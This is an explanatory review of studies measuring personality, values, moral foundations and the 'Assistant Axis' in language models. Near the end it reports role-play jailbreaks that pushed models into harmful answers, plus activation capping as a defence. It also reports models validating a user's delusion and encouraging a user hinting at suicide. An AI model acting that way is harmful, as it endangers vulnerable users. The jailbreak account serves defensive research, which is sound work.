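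Chance is less of a concern for Contreras's factors, because most of the 240 statements have little to do with any one factor. But both halves of the data came from the same 25 models, so high congruence shows that these models answer consistently, and a different set might give different factors. When Contreras left out each developer in turn, at least 90% of the statements stayed with their original factor. Verbosity changed the most, with its congruence falling to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

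The models also took a Big Five questionnaire. The largest correlation between a new factor and a Big Five trait was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, and none of the 25 correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests. Even if the factors and traits were unrelated, the largest of 25 correlations would typically be about 0.45. The new factors are therefore not just the Big Five renamed, though with 25 models some moderate overlap could easily go unnoticed. The comparison doesn't test whether the models' answers to the Big Five statements form five groups.

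### Human choices and the habit of agreeing

Contreras calls the structure "bottom-up", and the statements did regroup, with the Responsiveness factor drawing on eleven of the twelve original tendencies. But Contreras chose the statements from tendencies AI researchers already worried about, so no factor could reveal a difference nobody had thought to write about.

Contreras also had to choose the number of factors. Parallel analysis, which keeps factors that explain more variance than factors from random data would, suggested 19. Contreras judged most of these to be small side effects of the method, compared solutions with five to nine factors, and preferred five because they repeated well and were easy to interpret. The five explain 31% of the variance in the answers. In a stricter test, the five-factor model scored 0.65 on a fit index, below the minimum of 0.90 that Contreras had set in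 advance.

The published scoring key suggests a further problem, that the factors may reflect a model's tendency to agree or disagree rather than the content of the statements. Contreras worded about half of the statements in reverse to control for the habit of agreeing. If a factor reflects content, agreement should raise the score on some statements and lower it on others. Yet disagreement raises the score on all 29 responsiveness statements and all 26 deference statements, while agreement raises it on every statement for guardedness and boldness.

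Some of these statements nearly contradict each other. Agreeing that it states things plainly without qualification raises a model's boldness score, and so does agreeing that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. Agreeing that it treats instructions as a starting point lowers its responsiveness score, and so does agreeing that it follows them exactly. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest responsiveness score, 1.49 out of 5, so its average agreement with the 29 statements was 4.51.

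This would be expected if the factors partly measure how readily a model agrees with statements. Contreras acknowledges that agreement may inflate the scales' consistency but reports only small differences between ordinary and reversed statements within each factor. A single tendency to agree also can't explain why there are five factors, so the content of the statements must matter too. Still, a name like "responsiveness" may misdescribe what the 29 answers have in common.

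### Self-description and behaviour

To test whether the self-descriptions were accurate, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, and collected 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all 2,500 for the same five qualities, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
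|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about the models' behavior, but the models' self-descriptions were nearly unrelated to the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it as far more guarded.

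Noisy ratings explain only some of this. A correlation can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For guardedness that limit is about 0.78, but the observed correlation was −0.14. For verbosity the limit is only 0.56, so the observed 0.40 is fairly good, though its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. But self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

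Self-reports of responsiveness agreed much better with the model judges' ratings than with people's. The difference is only just significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. If it holds up, a researcher who checked self-reports against a model judge would think them accurate when human raters would not.

Earlier studies had found the same gap with human questionnaires. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' Big Five and self-regulation scores with their behaviour in tasks such as a card game that measures risk-taking. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but hardly changed how often it gave in to a user's opinion. Larger models matched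 the human direction somewhat more often, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, at 82%.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and moral values. The scores related to one another roughly as they do in people, but did not predict the models' behaviour. Models with lower sexism and racism scores sometimes showed more bias when they wrote reference letters or recommended neighbourhoods.

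Contreras found that self-report was still inaccurate when the questions asked about the right kind of behaviour, which removes one explanation for this gap. Contreras suggests that later training teaches a model to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making its behaviour match the description. The factors would then describe how models present themselves, and models could show real, repeatable differences on them that don't reflect differences in how they treat users.

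Another explanation is that the rating scale is at fault. The statements and the scenarios were meant to measure the same twelve tendencies, but their scores were unrelated across models (mean correlation −0.07). So a model's score can depend more on how a question is asked than on the trait it is about.

### Values read from free text

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges ten values in a circle. Neighbours such as self-direction and stimulation tend to go together, while opposites such as power and benevolence conflict. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) measured these values in 17 models both with rating-scale questionnaires and from free text, which allows a direct comparison of the two methods.

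For the free-text method, models answered open questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo broke their answers into single opinions. A Llama 3 8B model trained for this task then judged whether each opinion supported or opposed each value. In the questionnaires, almost all the values correlated positively across models because some models gave higher ratings to everything. Centring the scores did not fix this. In the free text, neighbouring values mostly correlated positively and distant ones negatively, as Schwartz's circle predicts.

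Since the models and the theory were the same, the difference must come from how the values were measured. This doesn't show that free text reveals the models' true values, because the Llama model that judged the opinions had also learned how people relate values to one another. If it tends to read support for stimulation as support for self-direction too, the two will correlate whatever the 17 models are like. Ye and colleagues suggest that this learned knowledge may explain why their results fit the theory so well.

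The same group later looked for values without starting from Schwartz's list. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected value words from model-written text, then measured those values in 33 models, each with 21 prompts that encouraged different values. They found five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. On the fit index that Contreras used, the five factors scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups of values and 0.23 for his ten separate values.

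The comparison favored the new factors, because the researchers derived them from half of the same measurements, while a program assigned the value words to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. None of the three systems meets the usual standard of 0.90 for a good fit. The five factors form a circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following, much as Schwartz places openness to change opposite conservation. So free text does not always produce Schwartz's categories, though a similar opposition appears.

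The way researchers collect answers therefore explains much of the disagreement between studies, but the methods that recover human structure also introduce some of it. The digital twins imitate people, and the free-text method relies on a judge trained on human values. Researchers could reduce the judge's influence by measuring the values of stimulation and self-direction from separate sets of a model's answers, so that the judge never scores the same opinion for both. If the two values still correlated across models, the judge would be a less likely cause.

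## Moral foundations: two studies with different answers

Ye and colleagues looked for a theory of human values in the text that models write. Two other studies looked for Moral Foundations Theory in models' activations. Their measurements agree more than their conclusions, which seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues conclude that models keep the moral foundations distinct, and regard this as support for theories with several foundations. Reblitz-Richardson, of Distiller Labs, concludes that the foundations share a common component, and finds no evidence that they group as the theory predicts.

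### What each theory predicts

Moral Foundations Theory makes two predictions that researchers can test in a model. First, the five foundations should be distinct, so that no single direction can represent them all. Second, care and fairness should group separately from loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Less Is Moral* (2026) notes that psychologists later added a sixth foundation, liberty, which Reblitz-Richardson groups with care and fairness.

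People don't fit these predictions neatly either. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analysed questionnaire answers from 11,496 people and found that five-factor models fitted poorly. In a model that did fit, care and fairness stayed intact, but the other three foundations split into five, including loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. These seven foundations still fell into the two broad groups. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* reports that other studies could not reproduce the five factors, especially outside Western countries. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of Dutch translations, considers a three-group version based on Richard Shweder's ethics of autonomy, community and divinity, in which sanctity would form its own group.

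The theory of dyadic morality, by contrast, holds that people judge an act wrong when they see "an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient", as its proponents put it in a passage quoted in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*. On this theory, people condemn disloyalty because they think it hurts someone. The simplest version predicts that a model has one main direction for harm and that all the foundations lie close to it.

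One result in people counts against the harm theory. *The Interplay Between Absolute Language and Moral Reasoning on Endorsement of Moral Foundations* used a measure of rule-based moral reasoning that puts most weight on harm. The effect of absolute wording on people's support for care and fairness depended on their scores on this measure, but its effect on the other three foundations did not. If harm lay behind every foundation, the scores should have mattered for all five. However, *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, written by supporters of dyadic morality, argues that the theory can be combined with lists of several moral concerns. Finding several directions in a model would therefore refute only the simplest version of the theory.

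Morality as cooperation, a theory by Oliver Scott Curry, starts from game theory and lists seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, loyalty to a group, returning favours, heroism, deference, dividing things fairly and respecting property. Some of these match a moral foundation, as deference matches authority. But the theory separates returning favours from fair division, which Moral Foundations Theory combines under fairness, and none of its seven domains is about purity. Neither study tested this theory. Testing it on the same texts would be fairly easy, since *MoVa* (2025) includes prompts for labelling texts by the seven domains with a language model.

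### Fourteen models and posts from Reddit

Yu and colleagues studied two assistant models in January 2026 and later extended the work to 14. The 14 are the base and assistant versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

They computed the vectors from one-sentence scenes, such as a teenager laughing at someone fumbling with their groceries. They started with a published set and had GPT-5 mini expand it to about 200 scenes per foundation, plus a similar number of breaches of social convention. Experts checked the labels. In a separate survey, 39 people rated the original and generated scenes as about equally wrong (3.45 and 3.31 out of 5). The survey didn't test whether people would assign the new scenes to the intended foundation.

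The researchers then projected labelled Reddit posts onto the vectors. Posts about a foundation usually scored higher on its vector than posts with no moral content, but the difference was small. Across the seven base models, authority posts were the easiest to separate from non-moral posts, and loyalty posts the hardest. In the median model, a randomly chosen authority post scored higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post about 61% of the time. The figure for loyalty was 56%, and guessing would give 50%. The best model averaged 66% across the five foundations.

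These figures also come from the best layer for each foundation, chosen from the layers where the vector pointed the right way. In the larger Qwen2.5 models, several vectors pointed the wrong way in many of the middle layers. Even a random direction would point the right way in some layers and show some separation in the best of them, so the paper's description of the foundations as "highly separable linear axes" seems too strong.

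To see how the foundations relate to one another, Yu and colleagues computed a vector for each pair, such as care minus authority, and measured how far apart the two sets of posts lay along it. They divided each distance by the spread within the sets. The results don't match the two predicted groups:

- Loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14 models, with distances from 0.06 to 0.27. Even at 0.27, the vector would put a random loyalty post and a random authority post in the right order only about 58% of the time.
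- Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. The exceptions were the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B.
- Sanctity was far from the other four in 12 models. In the Llama 8B assistant, it was 0.82 from authority, while loyalty was 0.07 from authority.

Care and sanctity are therefore each separate, while fairness, loyalty and authority are close together. Yu and colleagues cite research by Mohammad Atari and others that found that the relations among foundations vary between societies, and that fairness is not always linked to care. So a model that does not match the predicted grouping could still resemble some groups of people.

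In the January version, Yu and colleagues attributed the merging to assistant training, which rewards following instructions (like authority), being helpful (like loyalty) and avoiding bias (like fairness) all at once. But loyalty and authority later turned out nearly merged in the base models too. Assistant training therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may tighten the cluster in some models.

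Another possible explanation lies in the texts. *MFTCXplain* (2025) describes a study in which people who placed more value on care, fairness or purity used more words related to that concern, but people who placed more value on authority or loyalty did not. If people express authority and loyalty less distinctly in words, a model will have less to learn from. The choice of posts could also matter. If many of the fairness posts are about governments or employers, every model will place fairness near authority. Because all 14 models were given the same posts, their agreement can't rule this out.

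### What the vectors pick up

The sparse features closest to each vector suggest that the vectors capture topics as well as moral concerns. In the Llama 8B assistant, some features fit their foundation well, such as those for graphic descriptions of suffering (care) and roles in an organisation (authority). But GPT-5.1 also assigned a feature that responds to job titles like "assistant professor" to authority, and one about the strength of medical evidence to fairness. It found no loyalty feature with high confidence, which Yu and colleagues attribute to their limited sample of documents. Human reviewers corrected about 8% of the interpretations, but the remaining labels still match features to foundations too loosely.

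Steering with the vectors changes how models answer moral questions. Yu and colleagues pushed activations by up to 20% of their typical size and measured the change on a moral foundations questionnaire. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, at least one layer gave a steady change in the expected direction. They searched every layer for the strongest such response, which made a high success rate easier to reach. In the Llama 8B assistant, an equal push changed the care score almost six times as much as the authority score. Steering with ten sparse features instead of the vector increased the effect on authority nearly sixfold, which suggests that the authority vector leaves out part of what influences these answers.

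They also steered the models along a care-minus-authority vector while the models answered questions about Schwartz's values. Moral psychologists would expect a push toward care to raise universalism and benevolence and to lower tradition and conformity. The change had the expected sign in 76% of 84 comparisons, but a third of the comparisons used averages that included the other scores, so they were not independent. On a question about political ideology, only 4 of 14 models moved in the expected direction. The value results somewhat support the predicted contrast between care and authority, but they can't show where fairness or sanctity belongs, because the vector used neither.

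### Does separation count against harm?

Yu and colleagues argue that the separation between foundations supports pluralism, the view that morality has several foundations, over the view that all morality is based on harm. This is hard to conclude from their vectors because a contrast can hide harm completely.

Imagine a model that mostly represents morality as harm. Texts about every foundation have a harm value of 3, and texts about social conventions have a harm value of 0. Each foundation also has a topic of its own, such as bodies for sanctity or bosses for authority, with a value of 1. The two contrasts then give very different results:

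| Contrast | Harm in each vector | Cosine similarity between two foundations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Foundation minus social conventions | 3 | 0.90 |
| Foundation minus the other four | 0 | −0.25 |

In the first row, the vectors are almost identical because harm makes up most of each one. In the second, harm cancels because every foundation has the same amount of it, leaving only the topics. A researcher who used the second contrast would find five clearly separate directions, even though the model's moral representations are mostly about harm.

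Separating moral posts from non-moral ones doesn't settle the question either. In the imagined model, all five vectors from the first row would separate the posts well, since each would detect harm. The distances between foundations are a better test, but three of the five foundations are close together, and the remaining distances could come from differences in topic.

The January version of the study lists all the distances for the Qwen2.5-7B assistant, without dividing by the spread. The largest ones place sanctity, care and authority nearly on a straight line. Sanctity is 8.8 from care, care is 9.5 from authority, and sanctity is 17.9 from authority, close to the sum of 18.3. If the two shorter distances ran in perpendicular directions, sanctity would be only about 12.9 from authority. One dimension may therefore account for most of the separation in this model. That dimension is probably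 not harm, because care, the foundation most closely tied to harm, lies in the middle. The pattern could also be a quirk of Qwen2.5, since Khan and colleagues found that a single component dominated the activations of two smaller models in that family. Either way, these distances are weak evidence for five separate dimensions.

### Six probes in OLMo

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studies three base models from Ai2, a research institute. Two are versions of OLMo-2, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters. The third, OLMoE, has about as many parameters as the larger OLMo-2 but uses only a fraction of them for each token.

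Claude wrote the texts, 40 pairs of sentences for each of six foundations, including liberty. Each pair has a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. For each foundation, a linear probe learned from 32 of the pairs to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones. The probes correctly classified nearly all the remaining sentences, and Reblitz-Richardson used each probe's weights as the direction for that foundation.

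If the model had only a general detector of moral content, the six directions would nearly coincide, with cosine similarities close to 1. If it represented the foundations entirely separately, they would be close to 0. In the 1B model, the mean similarity was 0.26 at layer 7, so the directions are mostly different but share a component. Reblitz-Richardson calls this pattern "integration". The larger model and OLMoE gave similar results.

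Six probes for non-moral properties, such as sentiment, verb tense and grammaticality, had a mean similarity of 0.013, although they were just as accurate and came from the same procedure. However, the mean similarity rose to 0.53 when Reblitz-Richardson contrasted non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences instead of giving each sentence its own neutral partner. The choice of contrast can therefore create a shared component as well as remove one.

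The matched comparison shows that the procedure alone doesn't produce the shared component, but it doesn't show that the component is about morality. The component could reflect emotion, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the experiment lacks a control for this. A supporter of dyadic morality could also say that the shared component is harm. Verb tense and sentiment have little to do with each other, whereas the six foundations are all kinds of moral concern. Six emotions, or six kinds of crime, would be a fairer comparison, and they might share just as much.

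Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions span five effective dimensions at every layer, meaning that five principal components are needed to explain 90% of their variance. Five is the maximum for any six vectors, because the calculation first subtracts their mean. The six differences from the mean add up to zero, so the sixth is determined by the other five. Six random directions would also span about five effective dimensions.

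Reblitz-Richardson points this out but still takes the figure as evidence that the foundations have not collapsed into a single direction. The figure is not evidence of this, because nearly identical directions could produce it too. If the six directions had cosine similarities of 0.95 and differed only in small, unrelated ways, subtracting the mean would remove what they share, and the remaining differences would still span five dimensions. The low mean similarity of 0.26 is the evidence against collapse.

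A further result suggests that the foundations can be read from the model's activations but are not the main way it organises moral text. Reblitz-Richardson grouped the 7B model's activations on moral sentences without using the foundation labels, and the groups barely matched the foundations. The best match scored 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The other result comes from dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. If the model represented such dilemmas as combinations of their foundations, the direction for care-versus-authority dilemmas would lie mostly in the plane of the care and authority directions. On average, only 12% of a dilemma's direction (by squared length) lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with about 4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Some of the remaining 88%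 probably reflects style, because the dilemmas read more like stories than the single-foundation sentences do.

### A grouping test that could not reach significance

To test the predicted grouping, Reblitz-Richardson took the average similarity between foundations in the same group, subtracted the average for foundations in different groups, and compared the result with that for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are 20 ways to choose three foundations out of six, but only ten distinct divisions, because choosing care, fairness and liberty gives the same division as choosing the other three.

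The *p*-value is the share of divisions that do at least as well as the predicted one. Even if the predicted division ranked first of the ten, *p* would be 0.10, so no result could reach the usual threshold of 0.05. In the 1B model, the predicted division ranked fourth at best, with *p*-values from 0.40 to 0.80. Reblitz-Richardson rightly describes this as "no evidence" for the grouping, not as evidence that it is absent.

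The result also depends on including liberty. In the published similarities for layer 7, liberty is closest to authority and loyalty, perhaps because sentences about oppression usually involve people in power. Without liberty, there are ten ways to divide the other five foundations into a pair and a group of three. The predicted division moves from fourth to second, with a difference of 0.042. The top division, at 0.047, groups care with sanctity, and fairness with loyalty and authority. The same two divisions lead in the same order at the last layer, but the predicted one ranks highest at the first layer, where the directions are least reliable. Much of the failure therefore concerns where to place liberty, which the original five-foundation theory doesn't cover.

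Reblitz-Richardson's most consistent finding about groups is that care and sanctity cluster together at 10 of the 1B model's 16 layers, which crosses the predicted boundary. The paper suggests this is because both involve protecting something vulnerable. But at all three layers with published similarities, care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair (0.23 against 0.26 at layer 7, for example). They may cluster together because both are far from the other foundations, not because they resemble each other.

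### Where the studies differ

If care and sanctity are both outliers, the two studies found much the same arrangement. In all three of Reblitz-Richardson's published tables, fairness is closer to authority than to care, as in 12 of Yu and colleagues' models. Loyalty and authority are the most similar pair in two of the three tables. The studies reached this arrangement by different routes:

| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
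|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 base and assistant models, 7B to 70B | 3 base models, 1B to 7B |
| Texts for the directions | About 200 vignettes per foundation | 32 sentence pairs per foundation |
| Contrast | Other foundations or social conventions | A matched neutral sentence |
| Method | Difference of means at the last token | Probe weights, activations averaged over tokens |
| Relations among foundations | Distances between labelled Reddit posts | Cosine similarities between directions |
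| Evidence on grouping | How many models show a pattern | Rank among ten divisions |

The studies' different contrasts probably explain most of their disagreement about whether the foundations are separate. Contrasting one foundation with another removes whatever they share, while contrasting each with neutral text keeps it. Even in the same model, Yu and colleagues would therefore tend to find differences, while Reblitz-Richardson would tend to find a common component.

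The texts may matter even more. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in the 7B model from 30 of the original vignettes, five per foundation, using the difference of means. For each foundation, the cosine similarity between the direction from the vignettes and the direction from Claude's sentences was low, ranging from 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). By the same method, directions for different foundations computed from Claude's sentences had an average similarity of about 0.41. The authority direction from Claude's sentences was therefore more similar to a typical direction for another foundation from those sentences than to the authority direction from the vignettes. Averages over five vignettes are noisy, which lowers the similarity, but a gap this large suggests that a direction depends heavily on the texts used to compute it.

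Differences between models seem a less likely cause, since Yu and colleagues found similar patterns in most of the models they tested. But the two studies have no model in common, so this is a guess.

Neither test of grouping measures how much the result would change with different texts. Moral Foundations Theory predicts which foundations group together, so researchers don't need to compare its grouping with every other way of dividing them. They could instead resample the texts many times, recompute the directions each time, and check how often fairness is closer to care than to authority, which would avoid the limit of ten divisions.

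The most useful experiment would apply this test to texts in which foundation, setting and harm vary independently. People would write scenes that violate each foundation in the same settings, such as a hospital, an office and a family home. Each scene would have a neutral version in the same setting. Other people would rate how harmful and emotional each scene is. Researchers would then compute the directions in a few models from both studies.

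If Moral Foundations Theory is right about the grouping, fairness should be closer to care than to authority once the settings are balanced. If fairness is still closer to authority, the settings did not cause the earlier results. If the simplest harm theory is right, the directions for the foundations should nearly coincide, and removing a harm direction should remove most of what distinguishes them. Researchers could test the theory of morality as cooperation on the same scenes by adding labels for its seven domains. Care violations that harm nobody would be the hardest scenes to write, so the scenes would have to vary in how severe the harm is, not in whether it occurs.

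## The Assistant Axis: a leading dimension that no human framework predicted

Both studies of moral foundations began with concerns that psychologists had already listed. Christina Lu, Jack Gallagher and colleagues instead had models play many characters and compared the activations, without starting from a theory of personality. The largest difference they found, reported in *The Assistant Axis* in January 2026, was how much a character resembles the assistant that a model normally plays.

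### From roles to vectors

Lu and colleagues used three open models trained as assistants: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, ranging from consultant and analyst to ghost, hermit and leviathan. A language model wrote five prompts for each role. The three models then played the roles while answering general questions, such as how to prepare for future pandemics or what happiness means to them.

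A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the model was fully in character and did not mention being an AI, and a 2 meant it still called itself an AI but showed some attributes of the role. The researchers averaged each role's activations separately for these two scores, so a role could have two vectors. This gave 377 vectors in Llama, 448 in Gemma and 463 in Qwen. They also recorded each model answering the same questions without a role.

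### The first component

Four principal components explain 70% of the variance among Gemma's vectors, compared with eight for Qwen and 19 for Llama. If Llama's 377 vectors were spread evenly, explaining 70% of the variance would take more than 260 components, so the characters differ in relatively few main ways.

In Gemma, engineer, reviewer and planner lie at one end of the first component, and bohemian, hermit, wraith and bard lie at the other. The roles fall in much the same order in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. The researchers chose the component's name after looking at the roles. A better check on the name is that answers given without a role, which were not used to compute the component, lay at the same end as engineer and reviewer.

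For most of their experiments they used a simpler direction, which they call the Assistant Axis:

*a* = average activation without a role − average of the fully in-character role vectors

The Assistant Axis differs from the first principal component, although *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on personas, describes them as the same. Their cosine similarity is above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. A similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Only the principal component can provide evidence that assistant-likeness is the leading dimension.

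In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B, the Assistant Axis was not clearly the leading component. Answers given without a role did not lie at one end of the first component. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using the difference of means in future work. The abstract of the paper's version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, doesn't mention a leading component.

### The same analysis with traits

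The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits, using the difference of means between prompts that encouraged each trait and prompts that discouraged it. Four components explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven do in Llama. The first component is similar across the models, with correlations above 0.81. These are the five traits closest to each end:

| Model | Assistant-like end | Opposite end |
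|---|---|---|
| Gemma | methodical, calm, conscientious, moderate, structuralist | edgy, whimsical, mercurial, zealous, goofy |
| Qwen | calm, solemn, serious, methodical, conscientious | mercurial, edgy, temperamental, irreverent, manic |
| Llama | diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, strategic, earnest | flippant, impulsive, visceral, petty, bitter |

A personality psychologist would recognise much of this as a combination of agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism. The trait component is therefore not very surprising, but it isn't inevitable, because Geng and colleagues found competence and warmth when they used other traits and another Qwen model.

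The role component is harder to describe in these terms. A planner may be more conscientious than a bard, but human personality frameworks rest on the assumption that people answer as themselves, so they have no dimension for whether someone is speaking in their usual character or playing a part.

### Approval, immersion and style

Social approval probably plays some part in the axis, since developers train assistants to give answers that people approve of. This is especially likely in Llama, where the end opposite the assistant includes "petty" and "bitter". But approval doesn't seem to explain the whole axis. Lu and colleagues report that angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, whereas an approval axis would put them at opposite ends. Some of the traits don't fit either, since "whimsical" is not an insult and few people would take "solemn" as a compliment. Researchers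 could measure the part approval plays by asking people how admirable they find each of the 275 roles.

A more serious possibility is that the axis separates describing a character from performing one. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a small Gemma model as it answered as itself, played one of four personas, or wrote a story. Features linked to the assistant's traits and identity stayed active when the model played a persona, but were mostly inactive when it wrote about story characters.

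Other features marked what Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as a character instead of commenting on one. One of these features was active in 4% of ordinary assistant answers, 45% of replies as an English teacher, nearly all replies as a janitor, a robot or a dog, and every story. When the researchers suppressed it, the model sounded like an assistant trying to play a part.

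A single difference of means would combine the assistant's identity with its detachment, but the two rank the personas differently. The teacher was most like the assistant in tone and subject matter, while the robot had the strongest assistant-identity features, so "close to the assistant" can mean at least two things. The study covers only four personas, but it gives a reason to doubt that the Assistant Axis is one simple property.

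Writing style could also contribute to the Assistant Axis, since a wraith and a consultant write differently. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found an overlap of 0.18 between a group of eight persona directions and a similar group for style, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap and chance gives about 0.002. Most of what distinguishes those personas is therefore not style. But the study didn't test the Assistant Axis, and its contrast between formal and casual writing may miss the difference between a report and a poem.

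### Steering along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues gave the models prompts for 50 roles close to the assistant, then asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, Qwen in the role of an economist replied that a team at Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Under the same steering, Gemma tended to take on nonhuman identities, while Llama was evenly split between human and nonhuman ones. In the role of a planner, Llama gave its name as Ka'zion. With stronger steering, the models sometimes switched to mystical, theatrical prose.

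The researchers also tried 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by telling the model to play a harmful character. These produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without the character. Pushing the model toward the assistant reduced harmful answers significantly, while pushing it away increased them slightly.

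Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers developed activation capping, which intervenes only when a reading falls too low:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the lowest reading allowed. If *τ* is 5 and the reading is 2, the formula adds 3 along the axis. If the reading is 7, nothing changes. Capping at several layers at once in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a plain-language account of the study, puts the reduction at roughly 50%.

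Capping along the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation among the characters, worked less well for controlling behaviour, even though this direction had similar effects in the other steering tests.

### Drift in conversation

Harmful characters can also appear without a jailbreak. The researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code, but moved away from it when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

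In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening an AI mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama encouraged a user who hinted at suicide. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen was more cautious and Llama recognised the signs of distress.

A model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on a gradual "drift" away from the assistant with each turn. A numerical summary of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the answer had moved from the previous one. A request for a checklist could bring a model back toward the assistant. Like the emotion vectors in Claude, the axis may mostly reflect what the current text calls for.

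Position on the axis also predicts harmful answers only roughly. When the researchers assigned a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, the role's distance from the assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so distance explains about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. The model answered harmfully more often as a demon than as an angel, although both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

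### Human text or assistant training?

The axis does not seem to come from assistant training, because a base model has a very similar one. Lu and colleagues ran the same role-play answers through the base version of Gemma and repeated the analysis. The first component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the one from the assistant version.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the assistant version wrote all the answers. A base model will separate those answers if it can distinguish a consultant's report from a wraith's lament. The result shows that Gemma could represent the difference before it became an assistant, but not that the difference would be the leading dimension among characters in the base model's own writing.

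The researchers also took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and let them continue. Steering toward the assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The characters also described themselves as friendlier and kinder. In Gemma they became less outgoing and less anxious, while in Llama they became less creative and less curious.

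Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits from helpful human characters and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI. The steering results support this, since the direction already had a sensible meaning in the base models, but they don't show how prominent it was in those models. The description in terms of personality depends partly on the researchers' choices. The Big Five had no role in finding the axis, but a judge model sorted the self-descriptions into ten categories, five of which were the Big Five.

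*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3 7B. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of that training, and early vectors could still steer the finished assistant. However, the directions kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. The humour vector remained weak. The study did not test the Assistant Axis, but its results also make it more plausible that much of the axis comes from training on human text.

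### What went into the search

The analysis did not specify an assistant dimension in advance, so it relied less on human theory than a search for five personality factors does. But the list of roles still limited what it could find, just as Contreras's questionnaire could reveal only differences that its items covered. A list that mixes office jobs with ghosts and leviathans will tend to produce a large difference between the two groups. The questions matter too, because many were requests for advice or opinions, and an evaluator and an ordinary assistant would probably answer those in much the same way.

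The scoring may have favoured the result more directly. Gemma had 448 vectors for 275 roles, so at least 173 roles had two. The two vectors for a role differ in whether the model still called itself an AI, which is close to the difference the leading dimension captures.

Suppose each role has one vector at 1 and one at −1 on this difference, so the difference has a variance of 1. If the roles also differ in 20 unrelated ways, each with a variance of 0.5, the AI difference will be the first component but account for only 9% of the total variance. Repeating the analysis with only the fully in-character vectors would show how much the pairs contributed in the real models.

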